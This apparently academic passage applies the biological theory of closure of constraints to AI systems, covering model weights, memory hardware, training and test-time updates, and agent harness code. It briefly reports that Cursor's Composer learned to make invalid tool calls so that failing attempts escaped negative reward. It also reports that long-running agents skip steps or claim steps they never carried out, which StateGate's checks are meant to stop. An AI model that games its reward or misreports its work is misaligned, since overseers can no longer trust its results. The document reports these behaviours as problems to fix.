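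Garson's other example, panic disorder, is much harder to exclude. Someone who has had one panic attack watches for unusual sensations, mistakes a moment of lightheadedness for a heart attack, and panics again. They also avoid whatever set off the attack, so they never learn that it was harmless. The watchfulness and the false belief both affect how a sensation turns into an attack, and both outlast the attack and are kept going by further attacks. This looks a lot like two constraints that maintain each other, although one could object that an attack often strengthens the belief and so does not leave it quite unchanged.

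Rider answers that the panic system is only a part of a person, and that by Montévil and Mossio's own rule no part of a larger closed system counts as closed. This answer works only if the body needs the panic system to maintain itself, which is doubtful, even though panic certainly depends on the body. Garson anticipates a similar reply, that only parts that help the organism survive or reproduce have functions. He objects that the theory's defenders want it to cover ecosystems too, so they cannot tie it so closely to organisms.

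The panic disorder example is a stronger objection to the account of function than to closure. Garson allows that the theory might work as an account of biological autonomy. Montévil and Mossio say that every organism realises closure but that a system can realise closure without being an organism. So they would not have to call panic disorder, or a software agent, alive if it turned out to realise closure.

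Rider's broader reply is that the theory is a general model and should be judged by the research it guides. One example is work by Montévil and the cancer researcher Ana Soto on how breast tissue forms. They modelled breast cells growing in a three-dimensional mesh of fibres, where the cells affect one another both directly and by altering the mesh. In such a model, researchers can add or remove constraints one at a time to see what each contributes. This is useful, but they first have to decide what to treat as a constraint. Rider notes that a red blood cell can be a stable constraint in a study of the processes inside it, but part of the flow in a study of the circulation.

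## What counts as a process when the system is software

Every test for a constraint begins with a process in which some A becomes some B. When a cell digests sugar, A and B are fairly obvious, because sugar goes in and smaller molecules come out. For a running program, A and B can be identified in two ways. In physical terms, the computer takes in electrical energy and gives off heat, and charges move in its chips. In informational terms, a text gets longer or a file changes.

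Montévil and Mossio's formal definition allows both answers because it does not limit what A and B can be. But they wrote it for living systems, and they describe constraints as channelling a flow of energy and matter. A growing text is not obviously a flow of either, so the informational answer extends the definition beyond the cases they had in mind.

### One model call, described twice

The first model call in the coding example shows how the two descriptions differ. Before the call, the context includes the system prompt, the project's conventions and the programmer's request. The model then outputs a tool call for `npm test`.

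In the informational description, A is the context before the call and B is the context with the tool call added. The weights are a constraint on this process because the model would probably have produced different text with different weights, and the call does not change them.

In the physical description, A is the electrical energy the server draws during the call. B is the heat it gives off and the charges that now store the tool call. The weights also appear here, as charges in memory chips, and those charges change.

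The chips that run large models usually keep the weights in dynamic memory, which stores each bit in a tiny capacitor. A charged capacitor can stand for 1 and an empty one for 0. The charge leaks away, so a circuit has to refresh the memory by reading every cell and writing its value back, typically every few tens of milliseconds. If the interval is 50 milliseconds and a model call takes two seconds, the circuit rewrites the weights 40 times during the call. Reading a cell also drains it, so the memory has to restore the charge after every read.

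The charge is therefore more like an input, since the computer keeps losing it and drawing more from the power supply. The arrangement of charged and empty cells stays the same. The heart similarly burned its fuel and kept its architecture. Once we separate the charge from its arrangement, the weights are a constraint under both descriptions.

The programmer's request has a different role in each description. In the informational description, it is part of A, the text that grows into B. In the physical description, it is a constraint on the flow of energy, because the cells that hold it help steer the currents, as the cells that hold the weights do, and their arrangement is the same afterwards.

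| Item | Informational description | Physical description |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | constraint | constraint, as an arrangement of charge |
| Charge in the memory cells | does not appear | input |
| The programmer's request | part of A | constraint, as an arrangement of charge |
| Electrical energy | does not appear | A |

The disagreement is possible because reading a text doesn't use it up. A cell that breaks down sugar no longer has that sugar, but the request is still in the context after the model has responded to it. Conservation distinguishes enzymes from sugar very well, but it distinguishes much less in software, where almost everything a program reads is still there afterwards. One could even make the request a constraint in informational terms by defining A as the empty space after the context and B as the tool call that fills it. The first step of the test, naming A and B, therefore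 affects the result more in software than in a cell.

### Whether the stored weights really stay the same

A memory chip seems to fit Montévil and Mossio's view that the level of detail makes no difference to what counts as a constraint, even though its bits stay constant while the voltages behind them keep changing. The circuit only has to detect whether a cell's charge is above or below a threshold, so the relevant feature is which side of the threshold the charge is on. One can describe that feature in terms of voltages, and it stays the same as long as the refresh comes in time. In a footnote, Montévil and Mossio allow that some things might be conserved only at some levels, which they say would be "strong" emergence, but a memory chip doesn't seem to be such a case.

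The rule that stopped ATP from counting as a constraint on the reaction it powers raises a stricter worry about weights held in dynamic memory, because it excludes anything whose losses a separate process replaces. Dynamic memory loses charge in two ways. Reading a cell drains it, but the same operation restores it, so the cell resembles an enzyme that binds a molecule and then releases it. Cells also leak between reads, and a separate process does restore that charge. However, the model call does not cause the leak, which would happen even if the server were idle. The leak is therefore no more a flow from the weights into the call than an enzyme's slow decay is a flow into its reaction.

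Still, the weights keep their arrangement over two seconds only because the circuit refreshes them. A refresh is much faster than the call, so this is fast dependence, as with the enzyme in bone, except that each refresh restores exactly the same bits and not just a steady average. The refresh circuit is a constraint, but neither the model nor the agent code produces it. It supports the system from outside, as constraint C5 did in Montévil and Mossio's network.

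### Thousands of copies

A company may serve a popular model from thousands of servers, with many copies of the weights. This makes it less clear what has to stay the same.

For a single model call, the process is one physical copy of the model, which may be spread over several chips. If someone erased a copy in another data centre, this one would still output the same call to run `npm test`, so the other copies are not constraints on the process.

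For the whole service over a month, it makes more sense to consider the population of copies. When servers fail, their operators restart them and reload the weights from storage. Montévil and Mossio make a similar point about enzymes. By replacing individual enzymes, a cell repairs the population, and many cases count as either repair or replacement depending on the scale and on how one defines the object.

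The number of copies of the weights affects how many calls the service can handle at once, while the arrangement of bits in each copy affects the text. The comparison with enzymes is imperfect. If one enzyme molecule in 10,000 has the wrong shape, the reaction slows only very slightly, because the other molecules work on the same sugar. But a badly damaged copy of the weights may give a bad answer to every call it receives, however many good copies there are.

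The constraint could also be defined as the abstract pattern, the sequence of numbers, regardless of which machine holds it. It would then satisfy the condition of conservation whatever happened to the servers, because a sequence of numbers cannot decay and people can erase only its copies. Nobody could carry out the second step of the test, which is to remove the candidate and see whether B changes. This definition does match how people talk when they say that two servers run "the same model".

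In *On the Role of Constraints in the Emergence of Biological Organization*, Bich and Mossio (2011) attribute a constraint's causal power to a configuration, meaning parts in certain relations to one another. A configuration has properties that its parts lack separately, but only when it actually exists. This is a reason to look for the constraint somewhere between the raw material and the abstract pattern. A disordered heap of charged and empty capacitors would not produce a tool call, and neither would a sequence of numbers that no machine had stored. So "the weights" is best taken to mean the arrangement in the copies that take part in the process under discussion.

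### The case that software has no constraints

Some theorists of biology would object to looking for constraints in software at all. Their writings provide most of the material for the following argument:

1. Constraints are material structures that channel a flow of energy or matter.
2. Programmers can specify a program completely without describing the hardware it will run on.
3. Anything that people can specify without describing its material is not a material structure.
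4. Therefore, a program is not a constraint.

The first premise has good support. Mossio and Bich (2014) define closure in terms of structures that act as constraints on a flow of energy and matter in a system far from thermodynamic equilibrium.

For the second premise, Jaeger argues in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023) that engineers design computers to separate software from hardware as cleanly as possible. He explains this with the Turing machine, a mathematical model of calculation. A head reads a symbol from a long tape, looks up what to do in a table, writes a symbol and moves along. If the table is also on the tape, the machine is a stored-program computer, which can run any algorithm without any change to the head. Modern computers approximate this design, with memory chips in place of the tape. Jaeger concludes that algorithms exist in a purely symbolic realm,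 isolated from the physical details of the machine.

The third premise and the conclusion are a reconstruction. Jaeger does not argue that software has no constraints, and some of his wording suggests that it does have them. He calls constraints "boundary conditions", and uses the same term for an algorithm's instructions and the computing environment in which the algorithm runs. He objects that these remain "predefined and fixed", whereas an organism builds its own.

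Jaeger's main example is how a cell reads its DNA. It uses enzymes that it makes by reading that same DNA. These enzymes work only once they have folded into shape, which requires the right chemical conditions, and the whole cell has to maintain them. In a Turing machine, the equivalent would be a tape that helps to build the head that reads it. No ordinary program builds the processor that runs it. Jaeger accepts that programs can simulate such circular production, and he mentions models in which operations rewrite the program's own rules. But he thinks that AI systems do not work this way, and that even a simulation would leave out something essential about organisms.

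### Whether closure could be an algorithm

Rubin and colleagues make the related argument that no step-by-step procedure that a Turing machine could carry out can fully describe organisational closure. They call this an interpretative thesis and do not claim to have proved it. They also accept that computers can simulate many aspects of living things.

One of the disputes Rubin and colleagues discuss is whether closure is computable. Rosen claimed that no computer could fully simulate a system closed to efficient causation, but in 2009 Mossio and two colleagues published a computable model of this kind of closure. Rubin and colleagues reply that the model counts as computable only if a computation is allowed to go on forever. They think that verifying closure in a finite time would require solving the halting problem, which means determining, for every possible program, whether it will ever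 stop. Turing proved that no program can do this.

This step seems weak. Turing's result rules out a single method that works for all programs, but people can often tell whether a particular program will stop. Under the definition of closure of constraints, a computer could easily check whether each constraint in a finite list meets the two conditions, given the dependences between them. The difficult part is finding the dependences, which takes experiments. Rubin and colleagues describe their conclusions as provisional. They sort theories of closure by whether closure is computable, placing Rosen, Maturana and Varela on the non-computable side and Kauffman on the computable side, but they don't place closure of constraints.

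Rubin and colleagues' thesis is about whether an algorithm can capture the way an organism produces the conditions of its own existence. Even if they are right, it doesn't show that software lacks constraints. Constraints don't have to form a closed set to be constraints. An engine's cylinder is one, even though somebody else built the engine. Rubin and colleagues themselves write that AI systems depend on constraints from outside, although they may be using the word "constraints" loosely there.

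### A program on paper and a program in memory

The argument goes wrong at the third premise, because the word "program" has two meanings. It can mean a specification, which someone could write on paper, or a stored copy, which is a physical state of a particular machine. Only the stored copy controls what the machine does, since the processor's circuits switch differently depending on which memory cells are charged.

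If the third premise were true, it would also exclude constraints that nobody disputes. An engineer can specify the slope of an inclined plane without saying whether to build it from wood or steel. Biologists write the sequence of a messenger RNA as a string of letters and email it to each other. Montévil and Mossio count the molecule with that sequence as a constraint on the building of an enzyme, even though the string in the email constrains nothing in the cell.

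Jaeger could reply that the RNA is part of a cell that makes its own ribosomes, while the program depends on a processor made in a factory. That difference is important to whether the system is closed, but it doesn't affect whether the stored program alters what the processor does while remaining unchanged itself. The idea that machines have constraints is also old. Juarrero recounts in *Downward Causation* that the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that machines and organisms alike impose boundary conditions that harness their lower-level parts.

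In *The Physics of Symbols*, the biologist Howard Pattee (2001) describes genetic symbols as "energy-degenerate" and "rate-independent". The first term means that different sequences have about the same energy, so physics doesn't favour one over another. The second means that what a sequence specifies doesn't depend on how fast the cell reads it. Yet these symbols control the building of the cell, which is a physical process with definite rates.

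Pattee thinks this control requires what he calls non-integrable constraints. Such a constraint limits how a system can move at each moment without limiting where it can eventually get to. A standard example from mechanics is a car, which cannot slide sideways but can still reach any parking space if the driver manoeuvres enough. Rubin and colleagues report that Pattee regards the rules in DNA as "symbolic constraints", in a loop with the physical processes they control. On his view, something can be both a symbol and a physical constraint.

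Computer memory fits Pattee's description quite well. A chip can hold one pattern of bits about as easily as another, and a program normally gives the same output on a slow machine as on a fast one. Jaeger also draws on Pattee for the idea that running a simulation is an almost "physics-free" activity. The two uses can be reconciled because the physics of the chip does not determine which pattern it holds, but whichever pattern is there affects the currents.

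### Why stored bits barely decay

Another of Jaeger's comparisons is harder to answer. An organism must constantly work to stay in existence, whereas an algorithm "cannot" expend energy to persist, since people can store, erase and reload it as often as they like without affecting how well it works.

This is true of the program, but the machine uses energy to keep it in memory. A server that loses power soon loses everything in its dynamic memory. Even with power, refreshing the memory is not enough to preserve its contents, because if a stray particle flips a bit from 1 to 0, the refresh circuit will write back the 0.

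Many servers therefore use error-correcting memory, which stores a few extra bits along with each block of data. The memory computes these check bits from the data when it writes them, and computes them again when it reads the data back. The pattern of mismatches identifies the faulty bit. With r check bits there are 2^r possible patterns, and there must be one for an error in each of the 64 data bits, one for an error in each of the r check bits, and one for no error at all:

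2^r ≥ 64 + r + 1

Six check bits are too few, because 2^6 is 64 and the right-hand side is 71. Seven are enough, since 2^7 is 128 and the right-hand side is 72. With an eighth bit, the memory can also detect that two bits are wrong, although it can't correct them.

In Montévil and Mossio's terms, the refresh and error-correction circuits are constraints on a process of repair. The stored program depends on these circuits, much as an enzyme's shape depends on the proteins that help it fold, but the circuits don't depend on the program. People designed them, factories made them, and technicians replace them when they fail. Files on a disk need even less upkeep, because a disk keeps its contents for years without power.

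A file is more like the plaster cast than an enzyme. The note about Redis will persist without any maintenance by the agent. But one constraint can also depend on another for its production, and the contents of the note would not have appeared without the run in which the agent wrote it. So an agent's constraints could depend on one another even though hardware does all the upkeep. Jaeger could fairly object that such a system would still not maintain itself as an organism does, because it would have very little decay to resist.

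### Texts and files, timed in seconds

From here on, A and B are texts and files, and a constraint is a stored arrangement, such as a set of weights or a note, that takes part in the process. The informational description is more practical because an agent's builders can directly compare two versions of a file or a context, while nobody tracks the charges in a server's memory.

For most purposes, the physical description would give the same answer as the software description about whether the weights or a file are a constraint. If changing a file changes the text the model produces, it also changes the charges that store that text, because two different texts cannot have exactly the same stored form. If the file has not changed, some stored copy of it has kept its arrangement. The two descriptions can disagree when a computer moves data in the middle of a process. A service might handle one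 model call on one server and the next on another, so that the original copy of the context disappears while the context remains the same. In that case it is better to consider the population of copies.

An informational description of a process is not enough to establish its time scale. Jaeger notes that Turing machines have ordered steps but no clocks that measure real time, so an algorithm determines the order of changes but not how long each takes. To find out whether an agent's note lasts longer than the run it guides, one has to time both on an actual machine. τ is therefore measured in seconds, hours or days, even when A and B are texts.

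The choice of description matters most in two situations. The first is when the candidate is part of the growing text, as the programmer's request was, because it can then be part of A in one description and a constraint in the other. The second is when someone claims that an agent system is closed. The informational description leaves out the power supply, the refresh circuits and the chips, so it can make a system look more self-sufficient than it is. These omissions would not refute the claim, because a closed system can still need constraints from outside, but the claim would apply only to the stored texts and programs, not to the machines that hold them.

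## Model weights

When a model produces one token, A is the context so far and B is that context with the new token appended. If this takes 20 milliseconds, τ is 20 milliseconds. The weights are the candidate constraint.

Companies carry out a replacement test on the weights when they give some users a new version of a model and leave the rest on the old one. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, did this with its coding model, Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the new version's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and that users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. The weights set the probability of each possible next token, and the software then draws one. Two versions may well produce the same token, but a change in the probabilities is enough for condition I.

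A model call does not change the weights at all, so condition II holds without the approximations that biologists need for arteries. It also holds over a run of many thousands of tokens, as long as nobody installs new weights during the run.

### When the weights are the product

In training, A is the weights before an update and B is the weights after it. The simplest update rule is

W_new = W_old − η∇ℓ(W_old)

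Here ℓ is the loss, a number that measures how badly the model did on a batch of examples. The gradient ∇ℓ is the direction of change in the weights that increases the loss fastest, so the rule moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. The learning rate η sets the size of the step.

The training code is a constraint on this process because different code would produce different weights, and an update doesn't change the code. The training data are also a constraint, since different data would produce different weights and computing the loss doesn't use the data up. The optimiser, the part of the code that turns gradients into updates, is only partly a constraint. Adam, a popular optimiser, keeps running averages of recent gradients, which change at every step. Its update rule is a constraint, but the averages are part of what the process transforms, much as the heart contains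 both an architecture and fuel.

Cursor accidentally carried out a replacement test on the code that trains its model, Composer. The training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a program gives each attempt a score called the reward, and an update makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The code originally discarded any attempt with an invalid tool call. Jackson and colleagues found that Composer had learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts never received a negative reward. The discard rule had shaped the weights, even though training never altered the rule itself. The engineers fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

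Like an enzyme, model weights have two roles that fit the definition of dependence. They are a constraint at τ1, the 20 milliseconds it takes to generate a token, and a product at τ2, the time scale of training. A training step uses the old weights to compute the loss, but this computation is a shorter process within the step, and the weights stay fixed until it ends.

A single training step may take only seconds or minutes, but it adds very little to the weights' usefulness, which takes the whole of training to develop. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, writes that most providers release a new model every few months. If the interval is 90 days, a model running continuously at 20 milliseconds per token could write about 390 million tokens before it is replaced. Frozen weights are therefore a clear case of slow dependence.

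Model weights in use stay exactly the same until someone installs an update, which changes them all at once. Most slow things in biology change gradually instead, and Montévil and Mossio remark in a footnote that anything that changes smoothly is roughly constant over a short enough time. Weights are constant during a process only if no update interrupts it, however short the process is.

### New weights in the middle of a text

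To save time during reinforcement learning, engineers began updating a model's weights while it was still generating a text. In the conventional method, the chips generate a batch of texts and train on them only after the slowest one is finished. A long text can take several minutes, and many chips are mostly idle while the last texts are being completed.

*PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) runs generation and training at the same time on separate chips. After every training step, the generating chips pause briefly to receive the new weights, called an in-flight update, and then continue the texts they had begun. In the main experiment, 48 chips generated solutions to math problems and 80 trained a model with 7 billion weights. The model reached the same rewards about twice as fast as it did with conventional training at 32 steps per round.

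To avoid repeating work, the software stores intermediate results for every earlier token in the KV cache (for "keys and values"). PipelineRL keeps this cache after a weight update, so the new weights generate text using results that the old weights computed, as well as the words already written.

To test the effect of changing weights during generation, Piché and colleagues saved the weights after each training step and generated texts of up to 2,048 tokens, switching to the next version every 64 tokens after a slightly longer first segment. They compared the token probabilities with those of the newest version. The probabilities stayed close for texts generated with changing weights. They differed more for texts generated entirely with an old version, and the gap grew with the version's age. Recomputing the cache after each update made only a slight further difference.

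The weights are conserved while the model produces a token, because the software checks for updates only between tokens. In this test they are also conserved over each stretch of 64 tokens, but not strictly over the full 2,048, which span about 30 versions of the weights. Neighbouring versions are very similar, but the growing gap shows that the versions differ in ways that affect the output.

In-flight updates are now common in openly documented training. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports generation up to four times faster on the same hardware, without losing accuracy or discarding the cache. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes single attempts that span several versions of the model, and *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) used PipelineRL throughout its reinforcement learning. The idea is older than language-model agents. Piché and colleagues mention two systems for training on video games: IMPALA, which kept the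 weights constant for a whole episode of play, and SeedRL, which changed them during an episode.

All of these updates happen during training, where the texts are practice attempts. The updates are not evidence that anyone changes a finished model's weights while it is answering a user.

### Learning from the text or problem at hand

Some experimental models do change their weights in use, which researchers call test-time training. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, use the context itself as training data. As the model reads, it predicts each next token, and after a batch of about 1,000 tokens the software adjusts some of the weights to reduce the prediction error:

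W_i = W_{i−1} − η · (1/b) · Σ ∇ℓ_t(W_{i−1})

The sum runs over the b tokens in the batch. After the model writes a full batch, the software trains it on that text and then lets it continue. Each attention layer can draw on only about the last 8,000 tokens, so the changed weights have to hold the information from most of what came before.

The updates change only certain layers in the last quarter of the network. In a model with 760 million weights, about 88 million change, or 12%. The researchers added fixed layers beside the changing ones to protect what the model had learned in ordinary training. With a context of 128,000 tokens, a larger model of this kind predicted text slightly better than a standard one and ran 2.7 times faster, but it was poor at exact recall. It retrieved a long identifier hidden in that much text 3% of the time, compared with 64% for the standard model.

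During reading, the relevant process is the reading of a batch of 1,000 tokens, and all the weights stay the same within a batch. Over 128,000 tokens, only the frozen weights stay the same. The others are updated after each batch, 128 times in total, so it makes sense to treat the two sets separately. Clock time alone could be misleading here, because the model with 760 million weights reads a batch in under 9 milliseconds and its weights can therefore change more than once in the 20 milliseconds assumed for writing a token.

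Tandon and colleagues also describe the changing weights as a hidden state, the running summary that an older type of network carries from token to token. This description is probably better here, because reading a long text transforms these weights, so they belong to A and B, as the context does in an ordinary model. The constraints are the frozen weights, the update rule, and the stored values from which the changing weights start for each new text. Ordinary training produces these starting values, selecting them for how well the model does after the updates. A slow process therefore prepares the starting point for a fast one, as in Wilson and Prescott's simulation.

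The updates can be more frequent still. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, add a memory module whose weights, M, change with every token x_t:

S_t = η_t S_{t−1} − θ_t ∇ℓ(M_{t−1}; x_t)

M_t = M_{t−1} + S_t

The gradient measures how surprising the token is. S carries some of the recent surprise forward, so the module also stores what follows a surprising passage. η_t and θ_t control how much old and new surprise count. If handling a token includes both writing it into the memory and reading from the memory, M is conserved only during the reading. Behrouz and colleagues report better results than standard models with the same context window, and report handling contexts of over 2 million tokens. But *Titans Revisited* (2025) notes that the missing code and several unspecified design choices made the results difficult to reproduce.

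In both designs, the changes usually last no longer than the text. *ATLAS* (2025) prefers the term "test time memorization" because normally nothing learned carries over to the next context once the memory is cleared.

There is also a practical reason to leave most weights unchanged during use. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) points out that updating all of them makes the whole KV cache out of date. It estimates that one full update on a context of 100,000 tokens takes as much computation as generating 120,000 tokens. Its proposed method changes only the weights that form queries, which determine how strongly the current token attends to each cached entry, so the stored keys and values remain valid.

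Other methods train on a problem instead of a text. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to a single scientific or mathematical problem, using the model's own attempts as training data, and reports new best results on almost every problem tested. *CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds a curiosity reward, which discourages the model from dropping unpromising directions too early. This improved results on five mathematical tasks compared with otherwise matched training, using models of 8 to 235 billion weights. In this kind of training, the weights change only between rounds of attempts, so they constrain each attempt but not the whole search.

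A system can also combine a model whose weights stay fixed with one that learns. In *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026), a small model proposes changes in plain language and a stronger model turns them into complete solutions. Only the small model learns during the search, so its weights constrain the search only until their next update, while the stronger model's weights constrain it throughout.

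### When a model writes its own training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) presents SEAL, a system in which the updates can persist. The model reads a passage and writes statements that follow from it. A program then trains the model on those statements. To save computation, the program trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Before this, the model is trained with reinforcement learning that rewards it for writing statements that lead to useful updates. Accuracy on questions about a passage that was no longer in the context rose from 33.5% to 47.0%.

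In a second experiment, a small model chose its own training settings for visual puzzles, and 72.5% of its choices led to the right answer, compared with 20% before reinforcement learning. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers tested only eight puzzles and picked ones they knew the model could solve with good settings.

SEAL updates its weights once per passage or puzzle, however long that takes. The weights stay fixed while the model writes the statements and while it answers the questions, but change during the training in between. The statements are a constraint on that training because they affect the new weights without being changed themselves. The new weights therefore depend on text that the old weights helped to produce.

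Most constraints on the update still come from outside the model. According to *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a model could in principle write any code for changing itself, including changes to the program around it. In practice, both SEAL and the study's own experiments with an 8-billion-weight model let the model choose only data and settings, and people supply a fixed update procedure.

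### Products retrained within hours

Cursor retrains models that people are already using. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain reports that it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step, so each version serves at least 25 million requests. The speed matters because the training method works only with suggestions from the current weights.

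In Jain's simplified example, the reward is 0.75 for a suggestion the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one they reject and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, so training favours showing suggestions that have more than a 25% chance of being accepted. The model trained with the actual reward, which is more complicated, made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

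Cursor updates Composer, its model for longer tasks, in cycles of about five hours. In each cycle, it collects billions of tokens from user interactions, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts all the weights and tests the new version before releasing it.

At 20 milliseconds per token, a model writes 50 tokens a second, or 900,000 tokens in the five hours between updates. The dependence is still very slow compared with one token or a model call of a few seconds. A one-hour run that starts at a random moment has a one-in-five chance of including an update. A two-day run covers 48/5 = 9.6 intervals, so it includes nine or ten updates.

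If the two-day run uses each new version of the weights as it appears, the weights are not conserved over the run. They are produced faster than the process they are supposed to constrain, but this is not a sound case of fast dependence either, because Cursor retrains Composer to make the new weights behave differently. Cells, by contrast, can keep making the enzyme that hardens bone because each new molecule does the same job as the last.

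An update may not affect a run already in progress, since a company could keep every run on the version it started with. The weights would then stay the same for all 48 hours while newer versions served other users. Jackson and colleagues do not say which policy Cursor follows. An agent that resends its whole context with each model call, as Codex does, could easily switch versions between calls. Jackson and colleagues expect runs to get longer. Composer now usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but they think users of future agents may return only every few hours or less often. Runs could therefore become as long as the update interval even if the interval stayed the same.

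The following table converts the intervals to a common speed. Real systems run at different speeds, so the times are only for comparison.

| Source | Weights that change | Tokens between updates | Time at 20 ms per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behrouz and colleagues | memory module | 1 | 20 milliseconds |
| Piché and colleagues, cache test | all | 64 | 1.3 seconds |
| Tandon and colleagues | about 12% in one model | 1,000 | 20 seconds |
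| Jackson and colleagues | all | 900,000 | 5 hours |

Frequent updates also risk catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material can damage what a model learned earlier. Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that most work on agent memory avoids this by keeping the central model frozen. They propose that agents should learn quickly through their context and a memory store, and that the weights should absorb some of what they learn only occasionally. This would preserve slow dependence by design, but they don't test the proposal.

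### Altering a model and replacing it

Installing an update and switching to another model both replace the numbers on a server, but only the update's numbers are derived from the old ones. Training transforms the old weights, so different old weights would have led to different new ones. If a programmer switches an agent from one company's model to another's halfway through a run, the second model's weights are not derived from the first's. No process has altered the first model, which may still be running for other people. The run has a different constraint from that call onwards.

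Composer 2.5 is a borderline case. Cursor states that it built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an openly available model from Moonshot. If Cursor trained each version separately from Kimi K2.5, a run that switched from Composer 2 to Composer 2.5 would move between two related models. If Cursor instead made Composer 2.5 by training Composer 2 further, the run would move to an altered version of the same model.

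When a model is replaced during a run, each model is a constraint only on its own calls, not on the whole run. The run does not cause the switch, but the stricter reading of condition II also requires the first model's weights to last as long as the run needs them, and they do not. They affect later calls only through the text they left in the context.

An alteration is easier to treat as approximate conservation, depending on B. If B is the exact text of a run, even one training step can matter. If B is whether the agent's edits survive in the users' code, the versions in Cursor's comparison differed by only 2.28%, so under a tolerance of 5% set in advance, the weights could count as the same constraint throughout. But the 2.28% is an average over many users, and in a single run one different edit can change everything that follows. Two unrelated models might also do equally well on this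 measure, so distinguishing an alteration from a replacement requires knowing how the second set of weights came about.

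## Program code and tools

A model's weights affect which text it produces, while the agent code determines what text the model receives and what happens to its output. People can change this code without training the model. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) examines the source code of eleven coding agents. The largest has around a million lines. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, needs only about 100 lines for a loop, a prompt template, one tool that runs shell commands, a list of messages, and limits on steps and cost.

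Different parts of the code act on different processes. The loop acts on a whole turn, which goes from the context before a model call (A) to the context with the tool's result added (B). A tool definition includes a description and a function. The description goes into the context and affects which calls the model produces, while the function affects what a call does. A permission check affects whether a tool call leads to an action, and the stopping rule affects whether another turn follows.

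All of these are usually constraints. If someone replaced mini-SWE-agent's tool with one that could only read files, the agent could not fix anything, and using a tool does not alter its code. *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds its agent on mini-SWE-agent and keeps the same stopping rule, a limit of 250 steps. That limit is a constraint on the run. The step counter goes up with every step, so it is part of what the process transforms rather than a constraint, like the running averages in Adam.

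Programmers normally edit agent code between runs. Barbaste and colleagues compared eight of their systems in April and July 2026 and found, for example, that developers had moved rules about the agent's behaviour from the prompt into configuration settings. An hour-long run can easily start and finish between two such versions. If an update arrives during a run, the program usually keeps using the copy it loaded into memory at the start. The exceptions are files it rereads each time it uses them, such as a list of permitted commands. If the agent can write to that list, the permission check may change during the run.

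### The agent's code and the code it edits

The agent code and auth.ts, the file in the coding example, are both program code. But the repair turns the faulty auth.ts (A) into the corrected one (B), so in this process the file is the material and the agent code is a constraint.

When the agent runs the tests, A is the test command and B is the report of passes and failures. The file auth.ts is now a constraint, because its contents affect the report but testing does not change them. It becomes material again when the agent next edits it.

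The two kinds of code are easiest to confuse when a programmer uses a coding agent to work on that agent's own source. The copy of the program in memory runs the agent and constrains its editing, while the copy on disk is the product the agent edits. The edits affect the agent only after someone restarts it from the new files.

### One rule, written two ways

The project file in the example has an instruction for the agent to run `npm test` before committing (saving a set of changes to the project's history). A programmer could instead put this rule in the agent code, which would block any commit unless the tests had passed since the last edit.

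The instruction is part of the model's input, so it makes a call to `npm test` more likely. The check runs later, after the model issues the commit command and before the commit is made, and it works the same way whatever the model's weights are.

The instruction and the check can both be constraints, since each can be used without being altered. The check reduces the chance of an untested commit almost to zero, as long as it detects every way of making a commit, while the effect of the instruction depends on the model's weights and the rest of the context. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) calls an instruction in a project file a preference and a permission rule a control.

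Programmers often rely on an instruction in the prompt even when code could check the rule. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026), which covers 23 systems, reports that programs enforce 78% of their implemented rules in code. But 67% of the rules at the prompt stage are only instructions to the model, and code could check 268 of these. One trading program instructs the model to give at most eight indicators with exact names, but its code checks only that the reply contains a tool call.

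### Moving instructions into code

In *StateGate*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe a method for moving rules from a long prompt into code, to stop agents from skipping steps in long jobs or reporting steps they never carried out. They first shorten the prompt in other ways, such as removing repetition, and then ask four questions about each rule. If any answer is no, the rule stays in the prompt.

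| Question | Example of what stays in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Can a program decide whether the agent complied? | matters of taste and trade-offs |
| Does complying leave evidence on disk? | reasoning that leaves no record |
| Does the rule apply across a boundary between stages? | a one-off requirement within a stage |
| Can one delete the sentence without losing other content? | a sentence that also gives background knowledge |

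*ContextCov* (2026) turns project instruction files into executable checks. It has a similar limit, because it leaves some rules about a program's architecture to a model's judgement.

In StateGate, an ordinary program called the orchestrator divides the job into stages. It starts a separate agent for each stage and gives it only that stage's instructions and tools. When the agent stops, another program, the validator, looks for the files the stage should have produced. If any are missing, the orchestrator adds a list of them to the prompt and runs the stage again. After a set number of failures, it ends the job. The agent can record what it claims to have done, but only the orchestrator can write to the official record of progress.

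The orchestrator and validator stay fixed throughout the job, so they are constraints on all of it. The official record changes when a stage ends, so it is a constraint on each stage but not on the whole job.

Huang and colleagues also deliberately damage simulated output files to find checks that pass whatever the files contain. This tests condition I well, because a check that can never fail has no effect on the run.

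Huang and colleagues give a simple mathematical argument for using checks. If an agent follows each of m instructions independently with probability q, it follows all of them with probability q^m, which is 36% for 20 instructions and q = 0.95. If each check instead fails with probability δ, this probability becomes (1 − δ)^m, or 98% for δ = 0.001. They assume that q falls as the context grows and that δ does not, so their conclusion that long contexts don't affect checks follows almost directly from these assumptions. The formula also leaves out jobs that the orchestrator ends because the agent keeps failing a check.

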